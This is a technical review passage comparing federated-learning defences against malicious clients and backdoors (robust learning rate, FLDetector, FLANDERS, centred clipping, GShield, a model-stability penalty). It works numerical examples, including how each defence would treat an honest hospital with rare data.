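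They also tested attackers who reversed and enlarged their gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25 per cent with clustering alone and 93 per cent with clustering and norm clipping. This supports adding clipping to the flip score as well.

*Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) proposes the *robust learning rate*, which acts on individual coordinates instead of individual clients. At each coordinate, the server adds up the signs of all the updates. If 70 clients send a positive value and 30 a negative one, the total is 40. If the absolute value of the total is below a threshold, the server multiplies the learning rate by −1, which moves the parameter against the combined update. For example, if 20 attackers all send the same sign and the honest clients are evenly split, the total is 20 in absolute value. With a threshold of 21, the server then reverses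 the update, so the attackers can't move the parameter in the direction they want.

This can backfire when honest signs are noisy. Suppose there are 100 honest clients, no attackers and a threshold of 21. If the mean at each coordinate is as large as the noise, nearly every coordinate meets the threshold. If the mean is a tenth of the noise, only about 10 per cent do, and the server moves the other 90 per cent against the average update. The rule should therefore work better when clients take several local steps than when they take one, as in *FLAIR*, because taking several steps reduces the noise relative to the mean.

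AlignIns, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025), checks how well an update agrees with the overall direction and whether its largest coordinates have the *principal signs*, the most common signs among all clients. The server filters out updates whose alignment is unusual. Focusing on large coordinates reduces the influence of chance sign changes near zero, much as squaring does in the flip score. But the principal signs come from the current round, so honest clients can all change direction together without failing that check.

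### Predicting an update from earlier rounds

FLDetector predicts each client's model from earlier ones and flags clients whose models differ strongly from the predictions over several rounds, as *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) explains. To predict, the server takes the client's last gradient and adds an estimate of how much the global model's latest movement should have changed it. The estimate is that movement multiplied by an approximation of the curvature.

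Overshooting therefore need not look suspicious. In the earlier one-parameter example with curvature 19 and a learning rate of 0.1, suppose the parameter is at 1. The gradient is 19, the parameter moves by −1.9, and the next gradient is −17.1. The whole honest update has flipped sign, but the predicted gradient, 19 − 19 × 1.9 = −17.1, matches it exactly.

However, a client that reverses its gradient in *every* round can look fairly consistent. Suppose the curvature is 0.5 and the honest gradient falls from 10 to 9.5. The malicious client sends −10 and then −9.5, while the prediction for the second round is −10.5. The error is only about a tenth of the client's update, and noise could easily hide it, whereas the flip score would count the entire update as reversed.

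*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that FLDetector often fails to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributes this to differences between clients' data. One likely reason is that FLDetector uses a single curvature estimate for all clients. If an honest client's loss curves differently from the others', the prediction for that client will be wrong in every round.

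FLANDERS forecasts all the clients' models together. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series*, arrange the models from round t in a matrix Θ(t), with one column per client and one row per parameter. The forecast is

Θ̂(t) = A · Θ(t−1) · B

where A describes how the parameters influence each other and B how the clients do. The server fits A and B to recent rounds, measures how far each client's actual model is from its forecast, and keeps the clients with the smallest distances. Before it refits the forecast, it replaces the columns of rejected clients with earlier models or the global model, so that poisoned values don't distort later forecasts.

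For a network with 6.6 million parameters, A would have more than 40 trillion entries, so Gabrielli and colleagues use a random sample of 500 parameters. With 100 clients, A and B together still have 260,000 entries, and the server fits them to at most 100,000 observed values from the last two rounds. The server could fit those values perfectly without finding a real pattern.

FLANDERS relies on a premise close to the flip score's, that honest training follows a regular course when the learning rate is suitable. Its premise is weaker, because a regular course can include sign changes. The premise was checked by training on MNIST for 50 rounds and measuring how much information each model gave about the same client's next one. An honest client's models gave more information than a malicious client's under all four attacks tested. This is a useful check, but it covers one easy dataset and compares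 only two clients.

When 20 per cent of clients were malicious, FLANDERS identified all of them, with no false alarms, under three of the four attacks. The fourth was an optimisation attack like that of Fang and colleagues, the kind that prompted the flip score. Under this attack, FLANDERS caught only 13 per cent of the malicious clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, worse than the 20 per cent expected from choosing clients at random. It caught 58 per cent on CIFAR-10 and all on CIFAR-100.

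FLANDERS also identified every attacker when 80 per cent of clients were malicious, a level at which methods that rely on an honest majority can't be expected to work. Two details make this less impressive:

- Precision (the share of rejected clients that are malicious) equals recall (the share of malicious clients that the server rejects) in every reported test. This happens when the server rejects exactly as many clients as there are attackers, so it seems to have used the correct number.
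- In the 80 per cent run that they plot, the attack starts in the third round, which gives the forecast two clean rounds to learn from. Their general description of the experiments has attacks starting in the first round.

Attackers who know which parameters the server samples can send the values that FLANDERS forecasts for them. On MNIST, accuracy under this attack was 65 per cent with FLANDERS and plain averaging, compared with 78 per cent with plain averaging alone. When the attackers guessed which parameters were sampled, accuracy was 82 per cent with FLANDERS and 84 per cent without it.

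In the same experiments, FLDetector caught about 20 per cent of attackers when 20 per cent of clients were malicious, which is no better than chance. However, FLDetector averages suspicion scores over several rounds, and Gabrielli and colleagues chose a new random set of attackers in every round. Reputations based on the flip score would have the same difficulty, because every client would receive about the same number of penalties over time. Only the current round's penalty would separate attackers from honest clients, by cutting a client's weight to about 37 per cent of what it would have been with a reward.

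### Averaging out the noise

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi use history differently in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). Each client sends a running average of its own gradients:

average(t) = β · average(t−1) + (1 − β) · gradient(t)

An attacker who hides within the noise of a single round is easier to recognise over many rounds. If a malicious client shifts a value by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation in every round, the shifts add up to 20 standard deviations after 100 rounds, while an honest client's independent noise adds up to about 10 standard deviations.

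With β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, the running average raises the mean-to-noise ratio from 0.1 to 0.44. If the server also used the flip score and the reference direction was correct, a reversed honest update would score about four times as high as an honest one, compared with 1.4 times without the running average. Neither *TESSERACT* nor *FLAIR* tests this combination.

The server in *Learning from History* uses *centred clipping* instead. It starts from the last combined update, v, and computes

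new v = v + (1/m) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

where xᵢ is client i's running average and τ is the largest distance at which a client has its full effect. It can repeat this step within a round. As with norm clipping, attackers who make up a share P of the clients can move the result by at most P × τ in a single step. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* reports that performance was stable for values of τ from 0.1 to 1,000, and that accuracy could be good even without momentum.

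Centred clipping needs honest clients to share a direction, but it doesn't require gradients to keep their signs. *Clip21* (2023) points out that the method assumes an honest majority whose members all minimise the same function. Averaging makes differences between clients' data stand out more clearly, as does taking several local steps.

### Learning a profile, or making the model more stable

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) compares clients' updates with a profile of honest behaviour. The method assumes that no client is malicious during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds of training, called "safe rounds". In each safe round, the server measures the cosine similarity between the clients' gradients in the network's last layer, sorts the clients into two clusters and trusts the denser one. It records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities in that cluster. In later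 rounds, it rejects any client whose similarity is too many standard deviations from the recorded mean.

GShield was tested against label flipping, with data unevenly divided among clients. The test on CIC-Darknet2020, a set of network traffic records, began with five safe rounds, after which 25 per cent of clients became malicious. The model trained with GShield still recognised 77 per cent of examples from the attacked class, while models trained with four other defences recognised less than 1 per cent. But the results may vary considerably between runs. With the trimmed mean, for example, the figure rose from 15 to 76 per cent when the share of malicious clients increased from 5 to 10 per cent.

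The profile may also go out of date. If the mean gradient is as large as the noise, two honest gradients have a cosine of about 0.5. If the mean then shrinks to a tenth of the noise, the cosine falls to about 0.01. A server that learned the first value could later reject most honest clients. Sameera and colleagues trained for 50 or 100 rounds, and without an attack their models began to converge after about 50, so longer training would be a harder test.

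*Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence meant to limit the damage from malicious updates that the server accepts. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. A small change ε in the parameters changes the outputs by about J · ε, so a smaller J makes the model less sensitive to poisoning. Each honest client therefore adds to its loss a penalty proportional to the sum of J's squared entries. It can estimate this sum with one extra backward pass per batch.

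The defence assumes that most clients are honest and willing to use the penalty. When Guo and colleagues combined the defence with existing aggregation rules, accuracy under attack improved by 0.15 to 9.83 per cent. The largest gain was for the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 under *Little is Enough*. With the same rule and dataset, the gain under the attack of Fang and colleagues was 3.16 per cent. The penalty didn't help where the attack had already stopped the model from converging.

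It could also make honest flips less common, because much of a network's curvature depends on the size of J, and lower curvature means less overshooting. But the penalty also adds curvature, so only an experiment could show whether the flip score would work better.

### What the server needs instead

All of these methods relax the requirement that honest clients keep the signs of the last global update. But SignGuard and the robust learning rate need enough agreement among clients within each round, while FLDetector and FLANDERS need stored history and clients that return often. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that FLANDERS suits groups of organisations better than networks of millions of phones, where the server rarely selects the same client twice in a row.

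GShield needs a period without attackers, much as FLTrust needs clean data, except that GShield's trusted data belong to the clients. An organiser could provide such a period by vetting the first participants, but an attacker could join early and behave honestly until it ends. Client momentum and the model stability defence require honest clients to change how they train.

Some of these methods could work with secure aggregation, but the flip score cannot. The robust learning rate needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs, and clients could mask both before sending them. The server would need proof that each client's signs match its update, since a malicious client could otherwise claim thousands of votes. The model stability penalty needs nothing from the server. SignGuard, FLDetector, FLANDERS and GShield must examine individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

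The published accuracies can't show which method is best because the experiments differed. Xu and colleagues mostly gave 50 clients similar data and had them take one local step per round. Gabrielli and colleagues used 100 clients with uneven data, a full pass over the data in each round and attackers that kept changing. The GShield tests used only label flipping. None of these papers tests the flip score.

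### An honest client with rare data

Suppose one of 100 honest hospitals treats a disease that the others never see. At 1 per cent of the coordinates, its update is always positive and three times as large as the usual noise, while the other hospitals send only noise there. At all other coordinates, the hospitals are alike and the mean is as large as the noise. The estimates below show how the tests would treat this hospital.

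If the server used the flip score with c_max = 20, and scores varied by 30 per cent, it would penalise the hospital in about two-thirds of rounds, compared with 40 per cent for a typical hospital. The hospital's large values often oppose the reference, because at those coordinates the reference is mostly other hospitals' noise. As the server reduces the hospital's weight, the hospital influences the reference even less, and the server penalises it more often, in about three-quarters of rounds.

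SignGuard would probably keep the hospital's update, because its share of positive values would be only half a percentage point higher than normal. AlignIns would be more likely to reject it. Among the largest 3 per cent of the update's values, about 15 per cent would differ in sign from the majority, compared with almost none for the other hospitals.

The robust learning rate would not exclude the hospital, but it could do more harm to what the model learns about the disease. With a threshold of 21, about 96 per cent of the disease's coordinates would fail the test, because one consistent sign hardly matters among 99 random ones. The server would reverse the average update at those coordinates, including the hospital's contribution, and so move the model away from fitting the hospital's data.

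FLDetector and FLANDERS could accept the hospital's updates because their unusual values are the same in every round and so easy to predict. But if patients with the disease appeared in only one batch in ten, their effect on the update would be unexpected each time. FLDetector could also misclassify the hospital if the disease changed the curvature of the hospital's loss.

With client momentum and β = 0.9, the hospital would be about 1.65 times as far from the centre as the others, compared with 1.04 times without momentum. If τ equalled the typical distance, centred clipping would keep about 60 per cent of the hospital's deviation. The hospital would lose some influence, but the loss would not grow each round as it would under the flip score, where the hospital's reputation keeps falling.

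GShield's decision would depend on the safe rounds and on whether the disease affects the last layer. Its clustering always produces two groups, so the server leaves some honest clients out of the profile even when nobody attacks. If this hospital was regularly among them, the server could keep rejecting it for the rest of training. The model stability defence would never reject the hospital, because it leaves the choice of clients to the server's existing aggregation rule.
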